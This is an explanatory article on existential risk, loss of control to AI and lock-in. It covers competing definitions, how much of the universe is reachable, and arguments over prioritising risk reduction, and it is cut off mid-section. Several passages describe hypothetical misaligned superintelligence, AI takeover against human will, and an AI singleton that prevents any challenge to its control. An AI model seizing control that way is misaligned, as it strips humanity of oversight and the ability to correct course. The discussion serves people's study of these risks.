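# Who Decides Humanity's Long-Run Future: Loss of Control to AI, Lock-in and What Would Be Lost

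## What existential risk, the future light cone and lock-in mean

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of some other event that permanently destroys most of the potential for a good long-run future. Either outcome is called an existential catastrophe. Philosophers have studied existential risks under that name since the early 2000s, and a large part of the discussion is now about artificial intelligence. AI differs from threats such as asteroids and pandemics, which could end civilisation, because an AI system or the people who command one might also control civilisation, perhaps for as long as it lasts and wherever in space it spreads.

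The basic question is who would decide if one actor could settle what happens to everything reachable from Earth, and what would happen if that actor were not us. The possible actors include an AI whose goals nobody intended, an AI that people chose to put in charge, a small group of humans, and humanity as a whole deciding by some agreed procedure. Writers disagree about how bad each of these would be. Much of that disagreement is about ethics or technology, but some of it arises because writers use the same terms to mean different things.

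### The reachable future and who might control it

Nothing travels faster than light, so actions taken today can affect only the places and times that a light signal sent now could reach. That region is our future light cone. The cosmic endowment is the matter and energy that a civilisation from Earth could in principle reach and use. It is smaller than the contents of the light cone, because spacecraft travel more slowly than light.

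The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, points out that a technologically advanced civilisation would start with one planet and perhaps some nearby parts of the solar system, and would need billions of years to reach even 1% of the resources it could eventually obtain. He concludes that the quality of life just after advanced technology arrives matters much less than the track civilisation is then on. This is why there is interest in who makes the early decisions.

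Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. Misaligned AI pursues goals that its makers and users did not intend and would reject. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) gives an early example in which someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. This happens because its designers mistakenly gave it an overriding goal that they meant only as a means to other ends, not because the machine malfunctioned.

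A singleton, another of Bostrom's terms, is a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any challenge to its control. A superintelligent AI could be one, and so could a world dictatorship or a democratic world government. A singleton can be good or bad, and Bostrom lists the failure to form one among the ways a promising future could decay. Without one, rival factions might fight wars or burn up the resources of space in a race to colonise it.

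Lock-in is a state in which some values or institutions keep control for an extremely long time and nobody inside the system can change them any longer. A singleton, such as a world government, need not involve lock-in, since voters might be able to replace it. AI bears on lock-in because it could remove some of the ordinary causes of political change, such as the death of rulers. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) uses the idea more broadly. He argues that every existential catastrophe locks in a bad set of futures: a dystopia from which there is no recovery, or a world without humans or without civilisation, where nobody is in charge.

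### Bostrom's and Ord's definitions

In 2002 Bostrom defined an existential risk as one where an adverse outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". His 2013 definition counts extinction only if it is "premature", because the laws of physics will end any civilisation eventually, and Bostrom regards a civilisation that ends naturally after realising much of its potential as a success. It also specifies potential for "desirable" development, which brings in a value judgement.

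The 2013 paper sorts existential risks by their relation to technological maturity, meaning capabilities close to the greatest any civilisation could feasibly attain. Humanity might die out before reaching maturity, or survive but never reach it. It might also reach maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed", or reach it without such flaws and ruin its prospects afterwards. Bostrom notes that purely descriptive criteria are enough to identify extinction and stagnation. Judging a mature civilisation to be flawed or ruined also requires a view about what is valuable.

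Ord defines an existential catastrophe more briefly, as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". An event can be a catastrophe under this definition but not under Bostrom's. For example, a civilisation of AIs might replace humans completely and then flourish, with rich experiences, science and art, and settlements in other galaxies. Under Bostrom's definition, this need not be a catastrophe. If such AIs count as life, then intelligent life from Earth has not ended, and its potential for desirable development may be fully realised. Read literally, Ord's definition makes it a catastrophe, because humanity is gone, along with everything it could have become.

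Ord did not intend the literal reading. In an explanation reproduced in Convergence Analysis' post *Are existential risks just about humanity*, he says he puts humans at the centre because they are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons, and he wants "humanity" to include any new kinds of moral agents that humans give rise to. The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, therefore calls the two definitions "essentially equivalent". Bostrom's usage has varied too. As Torres observed in IEET's *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, the 2002 paper also describes an existential risk as one that imperils "humankind as a whole".

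A smaller disagreement remains over what an heir to humanity has to be like. Ord requires moral agency, while Bostrom requires intelligence plus whatever "desirable" turns out to require. Greaves, in the best definition she can find that rests on extinction alone, requires intelligence and sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. A civilisation of blissful AIs with no grasp of moral argument would therefore meet Greaves's condition but not Ord's, and the reverse is true of conscientious AIs that felt nothing. A new intelligent species that evolved on Earth after humans died out would be Earth-originating intelligent life but not our descendant, which is why Convergence Analysis prefers to speak of humanity "or its descendants". *‘Humanity’*, a philosophical paper on the word itself, argues that whether we ought to prevent human extinction often depends on what we take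 humanity to be, which depends in turn on what we value about humans.

"Potential" causes trouble of its own. One might take it to mean the value of the best future that is still possible. Greaves tests this against an imagined totalitarian world government that is almost certain to last until humans die out, but that has about a 1% chance of falling. The best possible future is still possible, so on this reading humanity has lost nothing, which is hard to believe. Greaves therefore prefers to work with expected value, the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities. An event C is an existential catastrophe if

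E[V] − E_C[V] > α × (E[V] − E_X[V])

Here E[V] is the expected value of the future as things stand, E_C[V] is its expected value if C happened, and E_X[V] is its expected value if humanity went immediately and painlessly extinct. The fraction α sets how large the loss must be for C to count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves suggests 90%, and thinks 50% would also be reasonable. In words, an existential catastrophe destroys most of the expected value that immediate extinction would destroy.

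Suppose, for illustration, that the future now has an expected value of 100 and extinction has a value of 0. The dictatorship is worth 5 if it lasts, but overthrowing it would restore the full 100. With a 1% chance of overthrow, the expected value after the takeover is 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 100, or about 6. The loss is about 94, which is an existential catastrophe at either threshold. An AI civilisation worth 60 would mean a loss of 40, which is not an existential catastrophe at either threshold. A future full of suffering could be worth less than 0, in which case the loss would be greater than from extinction.

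The formula concerns what C would cause rather than what it would be evidence of. Greaves explains the difference with a second dictatorship, which powerful AI has made permanent. Only the inner circle knows it is permanent, and everyone else still hopes it will end, which is reasonable given what they can see. Learning the truth would be terrible news for them, but the catastrophe would have happened years earlier, at the takeover. A loss of control over the future could likewise become final without anyone outside a small circle being able to tell when.

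### Extinction, loss of control and loss of value

Discussions of AI risk often conflate three outcomes that don't always occur together: humans die out, humans lose control of civilisation, and the future loses most of its value.

*Homo sapiens* could go extinct without anyone losing power. People might choose to change themselves with technology, generation by generation, until their descendants no longer belong to the species, and life might be better than before. Bostrom holds that such a change need not be a catastrophe in any sense and might be very desirable. He adds that permanently ruling it out could itself be an existential catastrophe.

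An example of loss of control alone is a benevolent AI that governs humanity well for ever. Some people in the industry expect roughly this. Ruxandra Teslo's *Handing over humanity* (2026) describes an employee of a large AI lab who foresees permanent disempowerment, in which humans survive but can never again steer civilisation. He told her that it was not his preferred outcome, but that it was much better than everyone dying. Such a world could keep its value if only happy lives matter, since a capable ruler could supply them. But if it also matters that people direct their own societies, the world has lost something, however comfortable its inhabitants are. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who grounds concern for the future in loyalty to a vast project that humanity shares across generations. On a view like that, good management by an AI might be a poor substitute for people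 carrying on the project themselves.

Value can also disappear while humans are alive and in charge. In Bostrom's example, a perfectly reliable genie offers humanity any future it wishes for. Even if everyone agreed on a wish and the genie granted it exactly, the result could be dismally flawed, because people might have been wrong about what was most desirable when they chose. Humans with full command of an obedient superintelligence would be in much the same position, so keeping control of AI does not guarantee a good future. The case for keeping control needs a further reason, such as the chance to notice and correct mistakes, which an irreversible wish would remove.

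Mixed cases are probably more realistic. Bostrom describes machines that replace biological intelligence but lack consciousness, leaving a wealthy and capable civilisation with nobody there to enjoy it. Intelligence thrives in that case, but humans, their control and the value are all gone. Greaves adds that AIs without feelings might replace humans and then create large numbers of other beings who live very well. That future might be good even though humans and their control would be gone.

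The distinction also affects how to read estimates of risk. In 2013 Bostrom reported that people who had examined the matter typically put total existential risk this century at 10–20%, though he said these figures rely heavily on subjective judgement. They cover stagnation and flawed futures as well as extinction, so they are not estimates of the chance that everyone dies. In an AI takeover, AI systems gain decisive control against the will of humans. We can't infer from an estimate of the chance of a takeover how many people would survive it or what the AI would do with the cosmic endowment.

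### The idea from 2002 to 2026

In the 2002 paper that introduced the term "existential risk", Bostrom traced man-made risks of this kind back to the first atomic test, when some people feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. He then ranked possible causes of sudden extinction roughly by probability, though he offered the order only as a basis for discussion. "Badly programmed superintelligence" came fourth, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we might all be living.

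A year later, in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argued that very advanced technology could sustain an enormous number of happy lives across the accessible universe, so every year of delay in developing it means that some of those lives are never lived. He still concluded that utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being, should put safety ahead of speed.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, co-founded the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 2000. His *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) treated the goals of a superhuman AI as a design problem that its builders would have to solve in advance. In later essays he argued that an AI could destroy people without hating them, if it had another use for the atoms they are made of. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, in part to study existential risk,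 according to *Existential risk*, an entry in the Alignment Forum's online reference for AI safety researchers.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought these lines of work together. He argued that high intelligence can go with almost any final goal, and that the first project to build a superintelligence might gain enough of a lead to form a singleton. If both are true, a mistake in one machine's goals could determine how the whole cosmic endowment is used. Ord's *The Precipice* returned to the full range of dangers and addressed a wider public. It describes the present as a period in which humanity's power has outgrown its wisdom, and predicts that over the next few centuries humanity will either act decisively to protect its potential or probably lose it.

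By late 2026 the people building AI were arguing publicly about control. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that on 25 November Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, rejected a press report that linked him with surrendering human free will to AI. Five days later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead its rival OpenAI, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. "People" can mean everyone or only a few. In August Altman had voiced a separate fear that a handful of companies or individuals would control AI and nobody else would have any say, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in…* (2026).

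## How much of the universe a civilisation from Earth could reach

Whoever ends up in control, the speed of light and the expansion of the universe limit how much they could reach. The space between widely separated galaxies is growing at an accelerating rate, which cosmologists attribute to dark energy, an unknown form of energy that fills space. A light signal from Earth will therefore eventually reach a fairly distant galaxy but never a very distant one, because the gap ahead of the signal widens faster than the signal can close it.

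### The affectable universe

Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, defines the "affectable universe" as the part of space that light leaving Earth today could eventually reach. It is a sphere around the Earth with a radius of 16.5 billion light years at today's distances. The observable universe, which contains everything whose light has had time to reach us, has a much larger radius of 46.4 billion light years. We could ever affect less than 5% of the galaxies we can observe.

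The radii of the observable universe and the affectable universe add up to 62.9 billion light years, the furthest that light from the Big Bang can ever get. That light has already covered about three quarters of the distance. Each year the observable universe's radius grows by about one light year and the affectable universe's shrinks by the same amount.

A signal from Earth can reach some galaxies more than 14.4 billion light years away, even though they are receding from us faster than light, because the expansion of the space behind the signal carries it outward too. That distance is often mistaken for the limit of what we could reach. A spacecraft that goes further than 8.2 billion light years, half the radius of the affectable universe, can never return to Earth or report back, even at the speed of light. Only about 2 billion galaxies lie within that distance.

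Ord estimates that the affectable universe contains about 20 billion galaxies and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. The figures are rough because galaxies vary widely in size and astronomers may have missed many faint ones. It is also unclear how much of the matter anyone could use, because about 98% of it is either dark matter, which we have little idea how to handle, or gas spread thinly between the galaxies.

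About three galaxies move out of reach every year, which is a large loss in absolute terms but only one part in 5 billion of the total. Waiting a million years would lose about 0.02% of the reachable galaxies, 100 million years about 2%, and a billion years about 20%. After roughly 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of our Local Group, which gravity holds together, would still be within reach. Ord concludes that a year's delay is worthwhile if it improves the speed of the spacecraft, the chance of success or the quality of what follows by more than one part in 5 billion.

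All these figures assume that the density of dark energy stays constant, as in the standard cosmological model. Physicists describe dark energy by w, its pressure divided by its energy density, which equals −1 if the density is constant. When Ord wrote, measurements put w within about 10% of that value. The picture would be roughly the same for any w between −1 and −1/3. Above −1/3, there would be no limit on the number of reachable galaxies, though most matter might decay before anyone reached it. Below −1, the expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms, and a civilisation might have much less time.

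### Settling other galaxies with self-replicating probes

Spacecraft, unlike signals, have to stop at their destination. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out what a settlement project would need. They wanted to sharpen the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens, by showing that a civilisation able to cross between stars could also cross between galaxies. They included technology that does not exist yet because they assumed that humans will eventually be able to do anything nature does, and that machines can take over any task people can do.

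The plan starts with a replicator, a machine that builds copies of itself from whatever material it finds. An acorn, which weighs about a gram, does something similar. Armstrong and Sandberg assume a replicator of 30 grams, including its manipulator arms and the AI that runs it. Their upper limit is 500 tonnes, taken from a detailed design published in 1980.

Energy for the launch would come from a Dyson swarm, a vast number of mirrors and collectors orbiting the Sun, built with material from the planet Mercury. Robots would start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface and use the power to mine the planet and launch collectors, which would supply more power for mining. Even if turning rock into a working collector took five years, this exponential growth would allow the robots to dismantle Mercury in about 31 years, with most of the mass removed in the last four.

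Electromagnetic launchers would then fire probes straight at every reachable galaxy, whereas earlier writers had imagined settlers travelling from star to star. In empty space, a distant target takes longer to reach than a near one, but little more energy.

Stopping is harder, because the probe must carry its own fuel to do so. The mass it needs follows from the relativistic rocket equation:

v = c × tanh[(u/c) × ln(m₀/m₁)]

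Here v is the speed the probe has to lose, c is the speed of light, u is the effective speed of the rocket's exhaust, m₀ is the mass at launch and m₁ is the mass that arrives. For a fission rocket u is only about 4% of c, so using one to stop a 30-gram replicator would take a launch mass of about 31 tonnes at half the speed of light and 32 million tonnes at 80%. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore pair each speed with a different rocket.

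| | Fission | Fusion | Antimatter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch speed, as a share of light speed | 50% | 80% | 99% |
| Launch mass | 35 tonnes | 15 tonnes | 5 kg |
| Range in billions of light years | 4.0 | 7.6 | 13.3 |
| Galaxies within range | 116 million | 762 million | 4.13 billion |
| Probes sent to each galaxy | 2 | 2 | 40 |
| Time to collect the launch energy | 30 minutes | 6 hours | 2.3 hours |
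| The same with a 500-tonne replicator | 938 years | 11,400 years | 4,390 years |

The six hours in the paper's title is how long the swarm of solar collectors would have to run to launch the fusion-powered probes. About 1.5 billion probes, each with a kinetic energy of 9 × 10²⁰ joules, would carry 1.4 × 10³⁰ joules in total. The launchers waste half of the energy they receive, so they would need twice that much. The swarm converts a third of the Sun's output of 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so it would take 21,600 seconds to supply that energy.

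On arrival, a replicator would land on an asteroid or planet, copy itself, build another swarm and send probes to the other stars in its galaxy. Two or three generations of copying would be enough to reach almost every star.

The ranges in the table are shorter than Ord's figures would suggest because they are for a coasting probe, which loses speed as space expands. A probe that stopped along the way to refuel could keep its average speed close to its top speed. At half the speed of light, it could travel half the radius of the affectable universe, about twice as far as a coasting probe, and reach about eight times the volume. That volume holds about 2 billion galaxies by Ord's count, compared with 116 million in the table. The table's number is lower partly because a coasting probe reaches less space and partly because Armstrong and Sandberg count only bright galaxies.

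### Dust and reliability

Armstrong and Sandberg name dust between the galaxies and the efficiency of the rockets as the weakest parts of their design. At 99% of light speed, a grain weighing 1.5 billionths of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade, about the most they assume a probe could survive. The number of probes needed for one to arrive, on average, is

R = exp(d × A × ρ)

where d is the distance, A the area the probe presents to the dust, and ρ the density of dangerous grains. For the furthest galaxies R is about 31, so they send 40. Even then, by the same formula, about a quarter of those galaxies would receive no probe at all.

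This result is fragile because a probe's chance of survival falls exponentially as the amount of dangerous dust or the area of the probe's front increases. With ten times as much dangerous dust, only about one probe in 700 trillion would survive the longest trip. The odds would be the same for a probe with a front of ten square centimetres instead of the one square centimetre assumed in the calculation. Armstrong and Sandberg accept that travel beyond the Local Group would become problematic if large grains were ten times as common. They also say that dust inside our galaxy might rule out launching directly from the Sun, so the probes might need a staging point outside the galaxy.

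The heavier probes look even more doubtful. A 35-tonne fission probe made mostly of uranium would have to be a rod about 18 kilometres long to have a front of one square centimetre. A thicker probe would take more hits, though it would be moving more slowly and could carry shielding.

Nobody has tested a machine over anything like the time these journeys take. A direct flight to the furthest targets would leave a probe dormant for billions of years. Shorter hops would reduce that to millions, but the probes would have to stop and copy themselves many more times. Ord suggests sending several craft that can repair themselves. Extra craft protect against independent accidents but not against a shared design flaw. Armstrong and Sandberg admit that there could be a fundamental limit on automation or on how long machines last, but reply that it would have to apply to every technology any species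 might invent. That is a good reason to doubt that such a limit explains why we see no aliens, but it doesn't show that the probes would work.

The energy budget is much more robust. Even the 500-tonne replicator would need at most 11,400 years of the swarm's output, which is negligible on these timescales. If travel between galaxies proved impossible, the Milky Way would still offer more than 100 billion stars, all far easier to reach.

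### Whether other civilisations will hold part of the region

The calculations so far assume that the affectable universe contains no other civilisations. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) argue in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* that it probably contains some. They model "grabby" civilisations, which expand in all directions at a common speed, visibly change the regions they occupy, and stop only when they meet each other.

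Their argument starts from the puzzle that humans seem to have arrived surprisingly early. Suppose life must pass through n hard steps to reach our level, each of which would usually take far longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing all of them within a time T is then proportional to Tⁿ. With six hard steps, the model's middle estimate, a planet that stays habitable twice as long is 64 times as likely to produce advanced life. Some stars last roughly two thousand times longer than the Sun, so on these assumptions most advanced life should appear around such stars, in the far future.

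Grabby civilisations would explain this, because if they will soon fill the universe, any species that sees an empty sky must have appeared before they arrived. Hanson and colleagues estimate three numbers for their model. They take the number of hard steps from the history of life on Earth, and the rate at which grabby civilisations appear from the assumption that our own date is typical of when they start. They infer the speed of expansion from the fact that we see no such civilisations. Slow expansion would leave huge altered patches in the sky, but if expansion is nearly as fast as light, any civilisation close enough to be visible would probably have reached us already. Hanson and colleagues conclude that grabby civilisations expand at more than half the speed of light.

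In the resulting simulations, grabby civilisations already control 40–50% of the volume of the universe. Each ends up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and our descendants would meet one of them after about 200 million to 2 billion years. At the density of galaxies that Hanson and colleagues use, the affectable universe would contain nearly 40 billion galaxies, so Earth's share would be between a few millionths and a thousandth.

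Delay would also lose us more, because neighbouring civilisations would settle the regions we had not yet reached. If contact with them were a billion years away, waiting a million years might lose us a few tenths of a per cent of our eventual share, roughly ten times Ord's figure.

The model is simple and the evidence for it is thin, since humanity is the only known example of when a civilisation might start to expand. The timing puzzle also largely disappears if there were few hard steps and planets around small, long-lived stars can't support advanced life. Hanson and colleagues reply that this requires ruling out such planets almost entirely, even though life might develop in many ways other than the way it did on Earth.

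We might also fail to notice an expansion. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines could spread without visibly altering galaxies, so an apparently empty sky rules out only conspicuous expansion. Ord describes how a civilisation could do this by delaying all detectable activity in each galaxy until its light would arrive too late to warn anyone in the civilisation's path. Hanson and colleagues allow that expansion might cause subtle changes that astronomers have not yet spotted. In that case their model would still apply, but they could no longer infer the speed of expansion.

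Alternatively, there may be nobody else nearby. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes travelling at half the speed of light could have reached us from more than 2.5 million galaxies if they had set out 2 billion years ago. If none came, intelligent life may be extremely rare, and most of the affectable universe may be unoccupied. The absence of visible aliens fits this explanation and the grabby one equally well. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom avoided the problem by counting only the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxy clusters that contains our galaxy, reasoning that a larger region is more likely to have other occupants.

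### From stars to lives

Bostrom's estimates of how many people these resources could support differ by dozens of orders of magnitude, mainly because some include only biological humans and others include digital minds (people who exist as software).

| Published | Region | Who lives there | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Virgo Supercluster, 10¹³ stars | 10 billion biological humans per star | 10²³ alive at once |
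| 2003 | Virgo Supercluster | Digital minds | 10³⁸ lives per century |
| 2013 | Earth only | A billion people for a billion years | 10¹⁶ lives |
| 2013 | Accessible universe | Biological humans | 10³⁴ years of life |
| 2013 | Accessible universe | Digital minds | 10⁵² lives |
| 2014 | Up to about 10²⁰ stars | Biological humans | 10³⁵ lives |
| 2014 | Up to about 10²⁰ stars | Digital minds | 10⁵⁸ lives |

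The digital figures come from dividing the available computing power by the amount one mind needs. *Astronomical Waste* assumes that a structure around a star could perform 10⁴² operations per second and that a human brain performs about 10¹⁷. Each star could then run 10²⁵ minds at once, and 10¹³ stars could run 10³⁸. On this basis, about 10²⁹ potential lives are lost for every second of delay in settling the supercluster. The biological estimate is more than 10¹³ lives a second.

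The 2014 estimates are from the book *Superintelligence*, in a passage that the online forum LessWrong reproduces as *Nick Bostrom how big is the cosmic endowment*. The biological estimate assumes that one star in ten has a planet that is or could be made habitable, and that each such planet supports a billion people for a billion years. For digital minds, the discussion post *Superintelligence 8* gives a total of 10⁸⁵ computational operations, or about 10²⁷ for each hundred-year life. Both estimates assume there are no other civilisations.

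Some of these assumptions are deliberately cautious. Ord's count of stars is ten to a thousand times higher than the one behind the 2014 figures, though it covers the whole affectable universe. Computing also takes less energy at lower temperatures, so a civilisation that waited more than a trillion years for the universe to cool could in theory perform up to about 10³⁰ times as many operations with the same energy. Ord treats this as an upper bound because hardware might never work reliably at such low temperatures.

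Newberry points out in *How many lives does the future hold* that Bostrom's figures describe how many people could exist, not how many we should expect. An expected number would have to allow for the chance that nobody settles space, or that those who do have no interest in creating people.

Whether minds are biological or digital matters far more than the physics, changing the 2014 estimate by a factor of 10²³. Travelling at 99% of light speed instead of 50% multiplies the number of reachable galaxies by only 36, and even the smallest share in the grabby aliens model would leave room for more than 10⁵² digital lives. However, if software cannot have experiences, the digital estimates should be zero. Even if it can, the number of lives may be the wrong measure. A reader commenting on *Nick Bostrom how big is the cosmic endowment* objects that the figures assume separate, short-lived individuals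 like us, when digital beings might be close to immortal, easy to copy, or more like a swarm than a group of people.

The estimate for Earth alone is 10¹⁶ lives, even without probes or digital minds. It assumes only that a billion people live here for as long as the planet stays habitable, which Hanson and colleagues put at about 1.1 billion more years for complex life.

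## From the size of the future to a priority for today

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. The potential size of the future isn't enough to establish this. Someone could accept every estimate of the stars and lives in the reachable universe and still think that poverty or disease matters more, because the distant future may be too hard to influence or because people who may never exist may have no claim on us. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* gives an influential argument from how large the future could be to what people should do now.

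### Why Bostrom puts safety before speed

The argument starts from four assumptions:

1. An advanced civilisation could use the resources of space to support an enormous number of people.
2. Their lives would be worth living. Bostrom considers this a weak assumption, because people commonly think that even today's lives are worth living, and a civilisation able to settle other stars could probably provide at least tolerable conditions.
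3. The value of lives adds up, so one person's welfare does not count for less because many other people are also happy.
4. A life counts equally whenever it takes place.

If all four are true, we lose something every year that space remains unsettled, and bringing settlement forward by one second would do more good than almost any charity. Bostrom draws this conclusion and then rejects it because it ignores the chance that settlement never happens. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas our actions could realistically delay settlement only by years or decades. Such a delay would lose a tiny part of the future, but an existential catastrophe would lose most or all of it. He writes that for utilitarians, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

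The argument also works under weaker assumptions. Welfare could include friendship, character and beauty as well as pleasure. Part of the value could come from diversity, to which each extra person adds less, as long as another substantial part keeps growing as people are added. Bostrom also allows some discounting of future lives, but only if the rate is very low or falls over time. At a constant 1% a year, a life 10,000 years from now would count for less than 10⁻⁴³ of a life today.

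Later writers often use "astronomical waste" to mean the loss from never settling space, or from settling it badly, as an Effective Altruism Forum entry also titled *Astronomical Waste* points out. Bostrom meant the loss from delaying settlement, which he thought mattered much less.

### How long a delay is worth

Ord's estimate that the affectable universe shrinks by one part in 5 billion a year lets us compare the two costs. Let V be the value of the whole cosmic endowment and p the chance that a good civilisation obtains it. Under linear valuation, which counts twice the resources as twice the value, a delay of T years costs p × V × T / (5 billion). Raising p by one percentage point gains 0.01 × V. The two are equal when

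T = 50 million / p years

If success is nearly certain, raising its chance by one percentage point is therefore worth about 50 million years of delay. If the chance of success is only 50%, the same increase is worth about 100 million years, because delay then loses less expected value.

Bostrom's figure in *Astronomical Waste* is "over 10 million years". He doesn't show the calculation, but 10 million years is 1% of a billion years, so he would get this figure by assuming that the resources last at least a billion years. Bostrom counts the energy that stars waste while nobody uses it, whereas Ord counts the galaxies that move out of reach. If there are rival civilisations, each year of delay could lose roughly ten times as much as Ord estimates, which would reduce the 50 million years to about 5 million. The conclusion is the same in each case, because nobody is proposing to wait a million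 years.

However, this argument favours delaying a dangerous technology only when the delay lowers total risk, including the risks that continue in the meantime. A ten-year delay would lose only one part in 500 million of the endowment. But if civilisation faced a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an existential catastrophe from some other cause, waiting ten years would add about 0.1 percentage points of risk, an expected loss 500,000 times greater than the lost galaxies.

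Bounded valuation, which gives each additional unit of resources less value than the last, would make the lost galaxies matter even less, so safety would still come before speed. It would also make the future as a whole less valuable, which would weaken the case for putting it ahead of present needs.

### Thorstad's objection

In his comparison, Bostrom treats existential risk as something civilisation has to survive only once. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad (2023) considers what happens if the risk returns every century. He grants his opponents' utilitarian assumptions, so his objection doesn't depend on an unusual view about ethics.

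In his simplest model, every century of human existence has the same value v, every century carries the same risk r of extinction, and nothing of value happens after extinction. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

With a risk of 0.1% a century, the future is worth 999 centuries. With a risk of 20%, it is worth only four.

Now suppose that we can remove a fraction f of this century's risk but can't affect later risks. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Survival is worth v/r, which is this century's value plus that of all the centuries we can expect after it. The gain is therefore

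f × r × v/r = fv

The risk r cancels out. A higher risk gives us more to prevent, but it also shortens the future we are protecting in exact proportion. Removing all of a 20% risk raises the chance of survival from 80% to 100%. Survival is worth five centuries of value, so the gain is 20% of that, or one century's worth. That is a great deal, but far less than the 10⁵² lives in some of Bostrom's estimates.

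Measuring risk reduction in percentage points weakens the case for prioritising it among those who think the risk is high. Cutting this century's risk by one point is worth half a century's value when the risk is 2% a century, but only a twentieth when it is 20%. Even a permanent 90% cut, from 20% to 2% a century, would add only 45 centuries' worth of value.

One reply is that later centuries will be worth more than this one. If civilisation expanded into space in all directions at a constant speed, the volume it occupied would grow with the cube of time, and its value might grow at the same rate. Thorstad calculates that, on that assumption, removing a tenth of this century's risk would be worth about 60 times the present century's value if the risk is 20% a century, and about 75 million times if it is 0.2%. Growth therefore greatly strengthens the case for reducing risk, but mainly if the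 risk is already low. Thorstad adds that the expansion would have to start soon, because a civilisation with a 20% risk each century has only about a 1% chance of lasting 2,000 years.

### The time of perils

Risk might instead be high now and fall later. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that technological civilisations pass through a "time of perils", in which they can destroy themselves but have not yet learned how to avoid it. Suppose that this period lasts N centuries, counting the present one, and that the risk then drops permanently from r to a much lower level s. The gain from removing a fraction f of this century's risk becomes

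fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × v(1 − s)/s

The first term covers the perilous centuries and is never more than v. The second covers the safe period afterwards, and it can be very large if s is small and N is short. Thorstad gives these values for removing a tenth of a 20% risk, measured in centuries like the present one:

| Risk per century afterwards | 2 perilous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
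|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

If the later risk were one in 100 million per century and the perils lasted two centuries, the same action would be worth about 1.6 million centuries, even without growth. In Thorstad's analogy, someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend should try hard to survive until Monday. But someone who faces the same danger every day for a year will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

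He then examines three reasons to expect a short time of perils. The first is that humanity will grow wiser. Ord hopes that it will acquire virtues such as patience and unity, as a person does when growing up. Thorstad thinks this is too vague to support such a large fall in risk. Several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's population. If one of them began to act for all of humanity, it would be protecting at most twenty times as many people. That might make it care up to twenty times as much about existential risk, but the argument requires a change thousands of times larger.

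Economic growth might also reduce risk. In a 2020 model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, richer societies gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they spend more and more on safety until the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but he objects that the model makes risk depend on consumption, whereas most of the risk people worry about comes from new technology. Safety technology can be dangerous too, because a system that can deflect asteroids away from Earth can also deflect them towards it. The model also assumes that societies spend the ideal amount on safety, although each country has an incentive to leave the expense to others.

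Finally, settling other planets would protect civilisation from local disasters. Ord compares this to the way a species outlives its individual members. But he puts natural existential risk at about 1 in 10,000 per century, compared with 1 in 6 for all existential risk over the next hundred years. A colony on Mars would do little to stop a superintelligence that had taken over the Earth. Settlements many light years apart would be much safer from each other, but Thorstad points out that building them would take many millennia.

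Thorstad deliberately leaves out AI, the possibility that bears most directly on control of the future. A superintelligence, or a government that relied on one, might become a singleton and prevent every later threat to civilisation, which would end the time of perils within decades rather than millennia. But it would end whether the singleton's goals were good or bad, so the development that made the future long enough to be extremely valuable would also determine who controlled it.

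Thorstad shows that people who believe current risk is high can't simply assume that reducing it is enormously valuable. They need risk to fall soon and stay low, but they don't need to be confident that it will. Suppose we give only a 1% chance to two perilous centuries followed by a risk of one in 100 million per century. Removing a tenth of this century's risk would still be worth about 16,000 centuries in expectation. To reject this conclusion, one would have to show that a short time of perils is extremely unlikely, and Thorstad argues only that the reasons for expecting one are weak.

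### Whether present actions have lasting effects

Even if civilisation lasts, our actions may make no lasting difference to it. Tarsney (2023), in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, examines the worry that the distant future is so hard to predict that most of the expected good we can do lies in the near term. He notes that we seem to have no body of forecasts looking more than a century ahead from which to judge their accuracy.

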